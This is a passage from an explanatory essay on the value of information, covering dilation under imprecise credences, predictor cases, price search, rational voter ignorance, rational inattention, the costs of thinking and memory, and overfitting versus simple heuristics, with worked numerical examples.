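Good's theorem also assumes that an agent's credences are single numbers. Someone who knows little about football might be willing to say only that Germany's chance of winning the next World Cup is between 0.1 and 0.9. Philosophers describe her state of mind with a set of probability functions, one for each way of making her credences precise. Learning can widen the range of her credences no matter what she finds out, an effect known as dilation.

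Wheeler borrows an example from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld. Someone tosses a fair coin unconnected with the football. The coin and the team match if Germany wins and the coin lands heads, or if Germany doesn't win and the coin lands tails. If p is Germany's chance of winning, the chance of a match is p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2. Since p drops out, the agent's credence in a match is exactly 1/2, despite her ignorance about football. But once she sees the coin land heads, there is a match only if Germany wins, so her credence spreads out to the range 0.1 to 0.9. If she sees tails, there is a match only if Germany doesn't win, and the range is the same.

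To act on a range of credences, she needs a further rule. One cautious rule is maximin, which picks the act whose lowest expected utility across the range is highest. Wheeler's agent must either accept a bet that wins €1 if there is a match and loses €1 if there isn't, or pay €0.50 to get out of it. Before she sees the coin, the bet has an expected utility of 0, so she accepts it. Afterwards, its lowest expected utility is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.80, so she pays the €0.50. She can foresee that she will pay however the coin lands, so she would prefer not to see it.

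Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, describe a similar case in which the agent can decline to bet. Two urns contain ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty are black and ten are white, but she has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. She can make a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The chance of black is 1/2, so the bet is worth 1 to her. If she learns which urn the marble came from, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the value of the bet anything from −1 to 3. Under maximin, she then declines and gets 0, so she would pay anything less than 1 to avoid learning which urn it was.

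Bradley and Steele explain what goes wrong by comparing the agent to a committee whose members each have precise credences. Mrs Black is sure all the black marbles are in one urn, and Mr White is sure they are all in the other. Either would be glad to learn which urn had been selected if they could then decide alone whether to bet. But they know the committee follows maximin, so whoever thinks the selected urn is all white will block the bet. Both therefore prefer the committee not to know.

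Bradley and Steele blame maximin, and recommend a more permissive rule that excludes an act only if some other act is better according to every member of the committee. Under this rule, the committee may either bet or decline after learning which urn it was, and nobody can predict which it will do. By Mrs Black's credences, learning could lead to an expected utility of −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on whether the committee bets in each case. Not learning is worth 1, minus whatever the committee pays to avoid the information. Neither option is clearly better, so the rule permits both. Bradley and Steele prove that the permissive rule never requires anyone to refuse free information.

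They concede that it still permits refusal, and think that no plausible rule for imprecise credences can do better. They therefore replace the principle that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational with the weaker principle that paying to avoid it should never be compulsory. This allows some odd behaviour. In the urn example, the rule permits any payment below 1.5, so the agent may pay 1.40 to stay ignorant, even though she is then left with a bet worth only 1.

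*When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2004) gives a more practical example of dilation. A doctor must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis, and 10% of such patients have tuberculosis. The doctor learns the patient's address and knows that tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but not which ones. If the doctor ignores the address, she will diagnose flu and be wrong 10% of the time. If she takes it into account in the usual way, she will find that the chance of tuberculosis could now be anything from 0% to 100%, whatever the address is. To get the best worst case, she would then have to choose the diagnosis by flipping a coin, and would be wrong half the time.

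Grünwald and Halpern prove that, in the worst case, no way of using the address does better than ignoring it. Their proof applies only if the doctor knows nothing about how addresses relate to the disease. If the doctor has even partial knowledge, ignoring the address may no longer be best. Once there are enough patient records, using the address does almost as well as ignoring it in the worst case and much better in most other cases.

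The doctor doesn't need to avoid hearing the address, since disregarding it is enough. In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, a preprint from July, Iskandar (2026) makes the ability to disregard information the condition for its being safe under maximin. The paper compares whole plans, each specifying what to do after every possible signal. As long as the agent can choose a plan to do the same thing after every signal, information never has negative value, because she can still guarantee herself whatever she could have without it.

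If no such plan is available, the value can be negative. In Iskandar's example, an agent can do nothing, which yields 0, or take a gamble that yields 1 if a signal matches a hidden fact and −1 if it doesn't. Both values of the signal are equally likely, and for all she knows, the signal might always match the fact or never match it. Without the signal, she does nothing. If she has to respond to it, by gambling after one value and doing nothing after the other, she will gamble half the time and, in the worst case, lose every gamble, so the value of the signal is −1/2.

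Iskandar's guarantee does not contradict the earlier examples, because it is for an agent who can choose a plan at the outset and keep to it. Wheeler's agent can plan to accept the bet however the coin lands, but under maximin she will abandon that plan when the time comes. The preprint describes the result as a counterpart to Bradley and Steele's, not a new general theorem. The guarantee is most useful for institutions. A health service deciding whether to fund a trial, for example, can usually keep the current treatment if the results are inconclusive.

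### A predictor who has anticipated the look

In some philosophical puzzles, a predictor foresees what an agent will do and arranges things accordingly before she does it. Her act cannot change what the predictor did, but it can be evidence of what the predictor did, and decision theorists disagree about whether that evidence should affect her choice. In causal decision theory, an agent weighs the outcomes of an act by how likely the act is to bring them about, and holds fixed whatever she cannot influence. In evidential decision theory, she weighs them by how probable they are given that she performs the act, so the fact that an act would be good news can count in its favour.

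In a case Schwarz calls "Rain", an agent will take either a black box or a white box, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. The weather has nothing to do with the boxes. A predictor has already filled them. If she expected the agent to look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she expected the agent not to look, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. The agent thinks the two predictions are equally likely. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time.

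Under causal decision theory, the agent reasons that looking cannot change what is in the boxes. If she doesn't look, she will take the white box, which she now values at $1. If she looks, she will have strong evidence that the predictor expected her to look, and will take the black box, which is worth $0.50 by her present credences. So she should not look.

Schwarz works through the case only under causal decision theory, but looking is also the worse choice under evidential decision theory, for a different reason. Not looking is a sign that the white box contains $2, so not looking is worth 0.99 × $2 = $1.98. Looking is a sign that the black box contains $1, so looking is worth $0.99.

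The two theories disagree about Schwarz's "Newcomb Revelation", a variation on Newcomb's problem. In the original problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take it alone, and left it empty otherwise. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because doing so is a sign that it contains the million. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the agent can't affect what is in the opaque box and will get $1,000 more. In Schwarz's version, the agent can look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor has taken this into account.

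Once the agent has looked in the opaque box, evidential and causal decision theory both recommend taking both boxes, whatever she saw, because this gets her an extra $1,000. For a follower of evidential decision theory, looking is therefore a sign that the opaque box is empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected value of looking is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, while the expected value of not looking and taking only the opaque box is $990,000. She should refuse to look, and would pay up to $979,000 to avoid it. A follower of causal decision theory would have taken both boxes anyway, so looking is worth nothing to her.

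Schwarz uses this case to find an error in Good's proof. The proof uses the agent's present credences about what she will find to calculate the value of looking. An agent who is confident that she won't look and will take only the opaque box is nearly certain that it contains the million. Good's formula therefore puts the value of looking at about $1,001,000. This is wrong, because if she looked she would probably find the box empty. Skyrms had tried to repair the proof by describing states of the world in terms of what would cause what. Schwarz doubts that this works, and "Rain" is a counterexample even under causal decision theory.

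In another of Schwarz's cases, the predictor is a psychologist who has not anticipated that the agent might get any information. The psychologist has worked out which of two boxes she would pick if she had no evidence about them, and has put $1 in that box. Someone who saw this hands her a note naming a box, and she is 90% confident that it names the right one. Under causal decision theory, she can expect $1 if she leaves the note unread and picks as she naturally would. If she reads it, she will follow it and can expect only $0.90.

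The agent in these cases still decides alone, even if the predictor counts as another agent, because the predictor has finished before the agent chooses. "Rain" would also work just as well without a predictor, since it only requires looking to be correlated with the contents of the boxes, and a common cause could produce that correlation.

Good's proof also assumes that the agent's possible findings form a partition, meaning exactly one of them is true. Schwarz argues that real findings never form a partition, because a person who looks out of the window learns both that it is raining and that she now knows it is raining.

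### Faulty theories or reasonable refusals?

Many theorists think it absurd to pay to avoid learning a relevant fact, and some fault any theory that recommends it. According to Neth, Wakker took his result to show that violating the principles of expected utility theory is irrational. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld say more cautiously that if a theory of rational choice should never require or permit paying to avoid free data, the only suitable theory they know is Bayesian decision theory with precise credences. Even Buchak considers it a serious drawback of her own theory that information can have negative value.

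These objections assume that expected utility theory never recommends refusing information, which Neth denies. Ann maximizes expected utility and has precise credences, yet she should refuse to see the coin if she thinks her chance of overreacting is above 1/7. If that is rational, refusing free information isn't absurd in itself, and critics of Buchak's theory or of imprecise credences need a different objection. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, then so is avoiding evidence, but they leave open whether to accept both or reject both.

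Neth's argument weakens the objection but doesn't defeat it, because Ann and Buchak's agent refuse information for different reasons. Ann would pay up to $0.33 to see the coin if someone could guarantee that she would weigh the evidence correctly. Buchak's agent is already certain that she will reason correctly, and she would still pay $9.90 not to hear about her ticket. Critics can therefore limit their principle to agents who fully trust their later reasoning and whose looking is not itself evidence about the world. Neither Ann nor the agent in "Rain" is a counterexample to this narrower principle, but the principle still counts against Buchak's theory and maximin with imprecise credences. Anyone who defends these theories has to show that the caution they allow is reasonable enough to justify paying for ignorance.

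## When do learning and thinking cost more than they return?

Most of the information that people turn down takes money or time to get. An ordinary theory of choice can account for this, since an agent should get information only if it is worth more than the money and time it takes. The bettor who expects to gain $0.25 from a weather report should buy it for $0.20 and turn it down at $0.30. It is harder to say how much information she should buy, when she should stop looking, and how much she should think about the decision.

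### When a little learning is worth nothing

Suppose the bettor can choose how accurate a report to buy. A report of accuracy p names the winning horse with probability p, whichever horse that is, so a bet on the horse it names has expected utility p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2 = 3p − 2. Since she bets only when her credence is above 2/3, a report with an accuracy of 2/3 or less is worth nothing to her. Suppose also that each percentage point of accuracy above 50% costs her one cent.

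| Accuracy | Value | Price | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | $0 | $0.10 | −$0.10 |
| 70% | $0.10 | $0.20 | −$0.10 |
| 75% | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0 |
| 90% | $0.70 | $0.40 | $0.30 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 |

A bettor who tried a cheap report first would lose money and might wrongly conclude that better reports were also not worth buying. At these prices, she should buy either a perfect report or none.

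The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general version of this in 1984. Under their assumptions, the first small amount of information adds nothing to an agent's expected utility. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2000) explains that free information is never harmful in this setting, so if it is worth nothing at first and something eventually, its returns must increase over some range. Most goods have diminishing returns, so it makes sense to buy a moderate amount, but buying a moderate amount of information can be worse than buying none or a lot. For example, someone who has time to read only the first page of a contract may do better not to read it at all.

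Weak reports can also be worth more together than separately. Two independent reports that are each 60% accurate are worthless alone. But they agree 52% of the time, and when they do, the bettor's credence in the horse they both name is 0.36/0.52, or about 69%. That is high enough to justify a bet, so the pair is worth $0.04. Free information may therefore make further information worth buying, though it may also replace information people would have bought. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) describes a laboratory test of how the timing of free information affects what people buy. When one answer was more likely than the other from the start, the timing changed how much information the subjects acquired, broadly as theory predicted.

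Whether small amounts of information are worthless depends on what counts as a small amount. A stable hand who knows the winner on one race day in twenty, and otherwise admits that he doesn't, supplies little information on average. Yet he is worth $0.05 a race, because the bettor wins a dollar when the stable hand knows. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, generalizes the point. He measures a source by how far it moves the agent's credences on average. If the agent gets each amount of information in its most useful form, even the smallest amount has positive value, and returns never increase. If she gets it in the least useful form, small amounts are almost always worthless. So the threshold matters most to people who can't choose the form, such as a patient who is offered only one test.

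### How long to search

In February 1959, Chicago car dealers quoted prices from $2,350 to $2,515 for the same model of Chevrolet. Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, used these quotes to illustrate how widely prices vary for identical goods, and asked how many sellers a buyer should approach. In his simplest example, half the sellers charge $2 and half charge $3. A buyer can expect to pay $2.50 after asking one seller, $2.25 after asking two, and $2.125 after asking three. Each extra inquiry saves half as much as the one before, so at some point another inquiry is not worth making.

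The same calculation works for the Chevrolet if the prices are spread evenly over their range. Suppose each visit to a dealer costs the buyer $10 in time and travel.

| Dealers visited | Expected lowest price | Saving from the last visit | Expected total, with visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $2,432.50 | – | $2,442.50 |
| 2 | $2,405.00 | $27.50 | $2,425.00 |
| 3 | $2,391.25 | $13.75 | $2,421.25 |
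| 4 | $2,383.00 | $8.25 | $2,423.00 |

She should visit three dealers, because the fourth visit costs $10 and saves only $8.25.

Stigler's buyer decides in advance how many dealers to visit. The economist Michael Rothschild objected in 1973 that this ignores what she learns as she searches (Baye, Morgan and Scholten, 2006, *Information Search and Price Dispersion*). If the first dealer quotes $2,355, she has no reason to visit two more. She would do better to use a stopping rule, deciding after each quote whether to go on.

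McMillan and Rothschild (1994), in *Search*, set out the best rule for someone who can always get another offer at a fixed cost, which is to set a threshold and accept the first offer that meets it. At the right threshold, the expected gain from one more visit equals its cost. If the Chevrolet buyer's threshold is R, the next dealer's price will be below R with probability (R − 2,350)/165, and when it is, it will be lower by (R − 2,350)/2 on average. Multiplying these gives the expected gain, and setting that equal to $10 gives a threshold of about $2,407. With this rule she still visits about three dealers on average, but her expected total falls to $2,407, $14 less than under the best fixed plan.

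When visits cost more, she should accept higher prices, up to about $2,465 if each visit costs $40. A wider spread of prices makes searching more worthwhile, since she can turn down the bad offers. But the rule assumes that she knows the spread. In an unfamiliar market, she also learns about prices from each quote and should adjust her threshold as she goes.

People don't follow such rules closely. In *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition*, Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues report laboratory experiments in which subjects gathered costly evidence before making a decision. Subjects gathered too much when they had to fix the amount in advance, and did not keep to a constant standard of evidence when they could stop at any time.

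The cost of searching can also eliminate the price differences that make searching worthwhile. McMillan and Rothschild summarize an argument by the economist Peter Diamond in which every store can supply an item for $1 and every buyer values it at $2. If the lowest price were below $2, the store charging it could raise it by slightly less than the cost of another visit without losing a customer. So every store ends up charging $2, however little a visit costs and however many stores there are, and buyers gain nothing by searching. Real prices do vary, which McMillan and Rothschild attribute to differences among sellers and among buyers, including differences in what buyers know.

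### Why most voters stay uninformed

The economist Anthony Downs applied the price test to politics. A citizen could study the parties before an election, but this improves the result only if her vote decides it. The value of studying is therefore

[probability of casting the deciding vote] × [gain if the better candidate wins] × [increase in her chance of picking the better candidate]

A week before the 2008 American presidential election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin used polls to estimate the chance that a single vote would decide it (*What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, 2009). The chance was about 1 in 60 million for the average voter, and about 1 in 10 million in the four states where a vote was most likely to matter. Suppose a voter in one of those four states would gain $10,000 if the better candidate won, and some evenings of reading would raise her chance of picking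 that candidate from 60% to 90%. The reading would be worth $10,000 × 0.3 / 10,000,000 = $0.0003 to her, or three hundredths of a cent.

In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, Downs (1957) concluded that most citizens should learn no more about politics than they pick up anyway from small talk or the car radio. Economists call this rational ignorance. He thought it was bad for voters as a group, because a government would have to serve the majority better if voters were informed. But each voter gets that benefit whether or not she reads about politics herself, so each leaves the reading to others.

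The theory also explains why people know more about some policies than others. A shoe tariff that costs a household $5 a year is not worth the household's attention, but a shoemaker's whole income may depend on it. Downs therefore expected producers to be well informed and to lobby hard, and governments to favor them over consumers.

Many people still follow politics closely, and Downs gave four possible reasons. They may enjoy it, expect a very close election, want to influence other people's votes, or want to lobby. Voters may also care about more than their own gain. Suppose the voter in the close state thinks the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people, and cares about them as much as herself. The stake is then $30 billion, and the same reading is worth $900, or $150 at the average voter's odds. Downs's conclusion therefore depends on voters being mostly self-interested,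 as well as on the tiny chance of deciding the election.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people buy more information than theory predicts. In *Voting with endogenous information acquisition*, Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim had laboratory groups of different sizes vote after each member chose whether to pay for information. In a working-paper version, they report that in most settings, subjects bought more than they would have if each had relied on the others as much as theory predicts. But laboratory groups are far smaller than electorates, so this is weak evidence of how people behave when their chance of deciding the outcome is one in millions.

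An electorate may choose well even if individual voters know very little. If a million people vote independently and each has a 50.1% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But voters may not acquire even that much information. In Martinelli's model (*Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?*, 2003), each voter pays to raise her chance of being right from 1/2 to 1/2 + x, and x shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows.

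The outcome depends on how much the first bits of information cost. If the cost is proportional to x², the probability that the better alternative wins settles between 1/2 and 1, at about 0.74 in one of Martinelli's examples. If it is proportional to x³, which makes slight attention even less costly, the probability approaches 1. But if even the first bit of information has a definite cost per unit, voters in a large enough election learn nothing, and the result is no better than a coin toss. Martinelli thinks the favorable conditions are plausible because slight attention takes people very little effort. He assumes, though, that voters' errors are independent, and a misleading news story that reached everyone could easily outweigh an advantage of 0.1%.

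### Paying for attention

Downs observed that even free data take time to absorb. The economist Christopher Sims built a general theory on this in *Implications of Rational Inattention* (2003). In his theory, all the relevant facts are available, but the agent, like a telephone line, can take in information only at a limited rate, so she has to decide what to attend to and how closely.

The theory needs a measure of how much she takes in, and Sims borrowed one from the mathematics of communication. The entropy of a set of credences measures how uncertain they are:

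Entropy = − sum over possibilities of [credence] × log₂[credence]

Entropy measures an agent's uncertainty in bits. An agent who thinks two horses equally likely to win has an entropy of 1 bit, and one who is certain of the winner has an entropy of 0. At a credence of 3/4 the entropy is 0.81 bits, so a report that is 75% accurate reduces the bettor's entropy by 0.19 bits. The amount of information in a source is the average reduction in entropy it produces, and the usual assumption is that attention costs a fixed amount per bit. If the stable hand knows the winner one day in twenty, he provides 0.05 bits on average and is worth $0.05, whereas a report that is 63% accurate provides about the same amount of information but is worth nothing.

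An agent who can direct her attention however she likes will choose the most useful form of information for her decision. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay worked out how she will then behave in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015). If c is the cost per bit, the probability that she picks a given act in a given state of the world is

P(act, given the state) = P(act) × 2^(utility of the act in that state / c) ÷ [the sum of the same expression over all acts]

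Here P(act) is how often she picks the act overall, which depends on what she expects before she gathers any information. At $1 per bit, the bettor should back each horse half the time and never stay out. If horse A is going to win, backing it has utility 1 and weight 1/2 × 2 = 1, while backing horse B has utility −2 and weight 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. She therefore backs the winner with probability 1/(1 + 1/8) = 8/9. Her bets are worth $0.67 on average and the attention costs her $0.50, which leaves $0.17.

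As attention becomes more expensive, she makes more mistakes, until at about $1.44 per bit she is right 81% of the time and just breaks even. At any higher price she stops following the races. An agent like this makes mistakes with small losses more often than mistakes with large ones, and she may never choose an act that looks poor in advance, even when it is best.

Experimenters can test the formula. Suppose someone earns a reward for saying which of two equally likely patterns is on a screen, and is right two times in three when the reward is $1, which is odds of 2 to 1. The formula predicts that doubling the reward will square the odds, so she should be right 80% of the time for $2 and 94% for $4. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (2023), Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh found that subjects did adjust their attention to the rewards, but in a way that costs proportional to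 entropy could not explain. The general idea that people ration attention according to the stakes therefore has better support than the formula.

### The cost of thinking

Thinking, like gathering facts, can cost more than it is worth. Downs remarked in a footnote that it can be efficient not to think logically if the return is smaller than the cost. Good's theorem leaves out this possibility because it assumes an agent who works out everything that follows from her evidence at no cost. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) point out in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* that Good himself was among the first to take the cost of computation into account.

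They give an example in which the standard definition of the value of information goes wrong. A secret number from 1 to 1,000 is locked in a safe, and an agent who learns it gains $1,000,000. The combination is a string of 40 binary digits, and someone offers her the first 20. Learning these digits leaves the probability of each secret number at 1/1,000, so the usual calculation puts their value at zero. But if she can try one combination a second, knowing them reduces the time needed to try every possible combination from about 35,000 years to 12 days. The digits are valuable because they save work, which the standard definition doesn't take into account.

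In their other example, an agent wins $1,000 for correctly saying whether a large number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for passing. The answer follows from rules she already knows, but Halpern and colleagues suggest that, without a computer, many people would sensibly pass on all but the simplest numbers. Some could do better by guessing "not prime", since only about one in 28 twelve-digit numbers is prime. If the number was picked at random from these, that guess gains over $900 on average.

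*Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, gives a method for deciding when a program should stop thinking. The value of a computation is the expected gain from choosing after it instead of now, minus the expected loss from the delay. Suppose a chess player has a move that she thinks wins 60% of the time, and another that seems to win 55%. She believes a minute's analysis has a 10% chance of showing that the second move really wins 75%, and otherwise won't change her mind. The expected gain from the analysis is 0.1 × (75 − 60) = 1.5 percentage points, so she should keep thinking only if having a minute less on her clock lowers her chance of winning by less than that. If she has only one legal move, she gains nothing by thinking about which move to play.

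To limit the computation needed for the estimate itself, Russell and Wefald often judged each step as if it were the last before acting. This can make a program stop too early. Halpern and colleagues describe an agent who gets 100 for correctly guessing a number between 1 and 100, and who can first ask yes-or-no questions. Her expected payoff is 1 with no questions and doubles with each well-chosen question, reaching 64 after six, and the seventh makes her certain of the number. Suppose each question takes 2 off her payoff. The first adds only 1 to her expected payoff, so a program that looks one step ahead would never ask it, even though all seven together would add 99 and take off only 14.

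A cost of thinking can also produce behavior that looks like prejudice. Suppose two people follow a trial in the newspaper and stop reading once one side leads by three items of evidence. One starts with a leaning towards innocence worth one item, and the other with an equal leaning towards guilt. The first two reports favor the defendant and the next six favor the prosecution. The first reader stops after two reports, convinced of innocence, while the second reads on and becomes convinced of guilt. Each reasoned correctly from what they read, and the first would also have been convinced of guilt after reading the whole series. Halpern and colleagues also use the cost of thinking to explain why first impressions have a strong influence.

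Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths extended this approach to human thought in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). They ask which of the mental strategies available to the brain would give the best results after subtracting the time and effort it takes, and compare that strategy with what people do. One application is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to whatever number they started from. If people adjust the number in small steps and each step takes time, they should stop before they reach the best estimate.

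A researcher who infers the costs of time and error from the behavior they are meant to explain could make almost any error look rational. Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues avoided this problem in experiments published in 2018 by varying the costs directly. People adjusted further from their starting point when errors cost more, and less far when time cost more. We wouldn't expect this if anchoring were a fixed defect, although the result doesn't show that people stop adjusting at exactly the best point.

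### Deciding how long to think

The chess player had to estimate what a minute's analysis was worth, and making the estimate also took time. She could first ask whether the estimate was worth making, but answering that would take more time, and so on without end. The regress problem is that if she must justify every bit of thinking before she does it, she can never begin.

In the 1950s, Herbert Simon avoided the problem by giving up the search for the best stopping point. His agent "satisfices", meaning she takes the first option that is good enough. She raises her standard if good options prove easy to find and lowers it if they prove hard to find. The buyer in search theory also takes the first acceptable offer, but she has to calculate her threshold, whereas Simon's agent gets hers from experience.

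A guess is often nearly as good as a calculation. If the Chevrolet buyer skips the calculation and accepts anything up to $2,425, she can expect to spend $2,409.50, only about $2 more than with the perfect threshold. If she guesses $2,390, the extra cost is about $4. Each further level of deliberation has less to gain in this case, so she can stop at a low level without losing much. This need not hold for every problem. The agent with seven questions loses 85, nearly everything at stake, by misjudging when to stop.

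Another answer is to learn in advance a rule for when to stop thinking. A chess player who has lost many games on time develops a feel for which positions deserve a long think, and using it takes almost no thought. Programmers can train a program to do the same, and evolution may have given animals similar rules. The effort of learning the rule is then spread over every later decision. But the rule can fail in unfamiliar situations, and checking whether a situation is unfamiliar requires more deliberation.

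Barton Lipman addressed the regress directly in *How to Decide How to Decide How to…* (1991). He modelled an agent who chooses an act, a way of choosing an act, a way of choosing that, and so on through infinitely many levels. He found conditions under which adding another level eventually changes nothing and the agent's choice is the best in her own judgment. So the idea of optimal choice need not be incoherent when thinking takes time and effort. But the result doesn't give an agent with two minutes to decide a way to get through infinitely many levels, so she still needs something like Simon's habits or a learned rule.

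Halpern and colleagues solve only part of the problem. Their agent chooses the program that does best after a penalty for running it, and the penalty can include how hard the program is to think of. But their model ignores the effort of comparing the programs with one another.

### The cost of keeping what one knows

Bostrom's list of reasons for ignorance includes the burden of storing what one has learned. Suppose it takes five minutes to memorize a table of train times and a minute a month to refresh it, while looking up a train takes 20 seconds. Over a year, memorizing takes 17 minutes, as long as 51 lookups, so it saves time for someone who takes the train more than about once a week. Others are better off knowing only where the table is.

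Knowledge also goes out of date. Stigler noted that if sellers keep the same price ranking, a repeat buyer should search more at the start, because what she learns will keep saving her money. The price rankings of Chicago's Chevrolet dealers in February and August 1959 had a correlation of 0.33, so a February list of the cheapest dealers was still of some use in August. For Ford dealers the correlation was zero, so an old list would not have helped.

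When an agent's memory is limited, using it for one thing means forgetting or failing to notice something else. Halpern and colleagues describe models in which an agent has a fixed number of mental states, and its current state is its only record of past experience. The economist Andrea Wilson showed that even the best agent of this kind can end up with polarized beliefs. Halpern and colleagues found simple rules that, in a world that changes only rarely, come close to the best possible results as the number of states grows. The same rules reproduce patterns in how people behaved in experimental tasks.

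A large memory is also slower to search unless the agent keeps the most useful items easy to retrieve. John Anderson and Lael Schooler examined whether human memory does this in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991). They measured how often words recurred in newspaper headlines and in speech to children, and how often the same people emailed Anderson. The longer it had been since a word or sender last appeared, the less likely it was to appear again, and this probability fell with time in much the same way as people's ability to recall things does. Some forgetting may therefore be useful, since the items that become hard to retrieve are mostly those a person is least likely to need.

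## Can more information or more thinking make decisions worse?

Even an agent with unlimited time, money and memory could make worse decisions with more information. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns an agent who gives every finding exactly the weight it deserves. An agent who can't do that may treat a coincidence as a pattern, or let an irrelevant fact weaken a sound judgment. More thinking can also hurt if the agent is liable to replace a right answer with a wrong one. An ideal reasoner with the same material would not be worse off in any of these cases, so the harm comes from how the actual agent uses it.

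### Fitting the noise

Suppose a baker opens six days a week and wants to predict how many loaves she will sell each day. Her true average is 95 loaves on each of the first three days and 105 on each of the last three, but she doesn't know this. Sales also vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 20 loaves. She has four weeks of records. She can predict each day's sales from the average for that day of the week or from the average of all 24 records.

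Statisticians split the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

Expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

If the baker made her prediction many times, each time from a different four weeks of records, her predictions would vary. Bias is the gap between their average and her true average sales. Variance measures how much the predictions differ from one another. Noise is the chance variation in the sales themselves, which no method can predict.

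| Method | Records | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One average for all days | 4 weeks | 25 | 16.7 | 400 | 441.7 |
| A separate average for each day | 4 weeks | 0 | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| One average for all days | 52 weeks | 25 | 1.3 | 400 | 426.3 |
| A separate average for each day | 52 weeks | 0 | 7.7 | 400 | 407.7 |

If she ignores the day, her predictions are off by 5 loaves on average, which adds 25 to the total. But an average of all 24 records is much steadier than an average of the four for a single day, and with so few records, that steadiness outweighs the added error. She therefore predicts better by ignoring something that affects her sales. Once she has 14 weeks of records, the separate averages for each day become more accurate than the single average.

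In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) show the same effect with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves to random samples of 30 days and used the curves to predict temperatures on the other days. Curves with more adjustable terms always fitted the sample better, but a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4, gave the best predictions. They also invented a temperature pattern that was exactly a polynomial of degree 3. A curve of degree 2, which is too simple to match that pattern, predicted it better than a curve of degree 10, which could have matched it perfectly.

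### Simple rules against complex methods

Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that a rule of thumb can both save effort and be more accurate. Psychologists had usually explained such rules as a way of saving effort by giving up some accuracy. Gigerenzer and Brighton's main example is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein described in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996). A person using this rule to judge which of two German cities is larger starts with the most reliable cue she knows, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. If only one city has a team, she picks that city and ignores everything else. If both or neither have one, she moves to the next most reliable cue.

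In *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (1999), Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression and tallying on 20 data sets. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, estimates the best weight for every cue. Tallying gives every cue the same weight and counts how many favour each side. The questions were all comparisons, such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. The researchers fitted each method to half the data and tested it on the other half.

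| Method | Cues used, on average | Correct on the data it was fitted to | Correct on new data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression came first on the data it was fitted to and last on new data. The margins were small, but decision theorists who heard about the experiment beforehand expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 points worse than regression.

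When Brighton tested take-the-best on city populations against a neural network and three other complex methods, using only cities the methods had not learned from, take-the-best did better at every sample size. In an earlier test of the same methods, published by Nick Chater and colleagues in 2003, the complex methods had seemed to do better once they could learn from more than about 40% of the cities. But that test included cities the methods had already learned from, which favours methods that fit noise.

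Most of these comparisons come from the group that proposed the rule, though the group also reports failures. Gigerenzer and Brighton constructed an artificial environment in which take-the-best had no bias but still predicted less accurately than a more laborious version that accounts for how the cues overlap. Take-the-best had more variance there, so simplicity doesn't guarantee steadier predictions.

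### Using information lightly instead of ignoring it

The baker can get a lower total than either method gives by starting from the average of all 24 records and moving one-fifth of the way towards the average for the day in question. Her bias² is then 16 and her variance 20, so the total is 436. Statisticians call this kind of compromise regularization. After a year, she should move about four-fifths of the way, and the total is then about 406.

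In *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors* (2018), a reply to Gigerenzer's group, Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love prove that tallying and take-the-best are equivalent to Bayesian methods that start with infinitely strong assumptions about how the cues matter. Ordinary regression, at the other extreme, starts with almost no assumptions. In all of their simulations, methods with assumptions of intermediate strength did best, which suggests that giving information less weight is better than discarding it.

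The less-is-more results are therefore consistent with Good's theorem. A baker who takes each day's average at face value acts as if the true averages might differ by any amount, which she is unlikely to believe. If she had sensible expectations about the differences and conditionalized on her records, knowing the day would help her.

But to know how far to move, she needs to know how much the days really differ. If she expected them to differ from the overall average by about 20 loaves instead of 5, she would go four-fifths of the way after only four weeks. Her total would be about 471, worse than if she had ignored the day. So someone who doesn't know how much a cue matters and has little data to learn from, as is often the case with a new problem, can do better by ignoring it.

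### When a name you don't know is a clue

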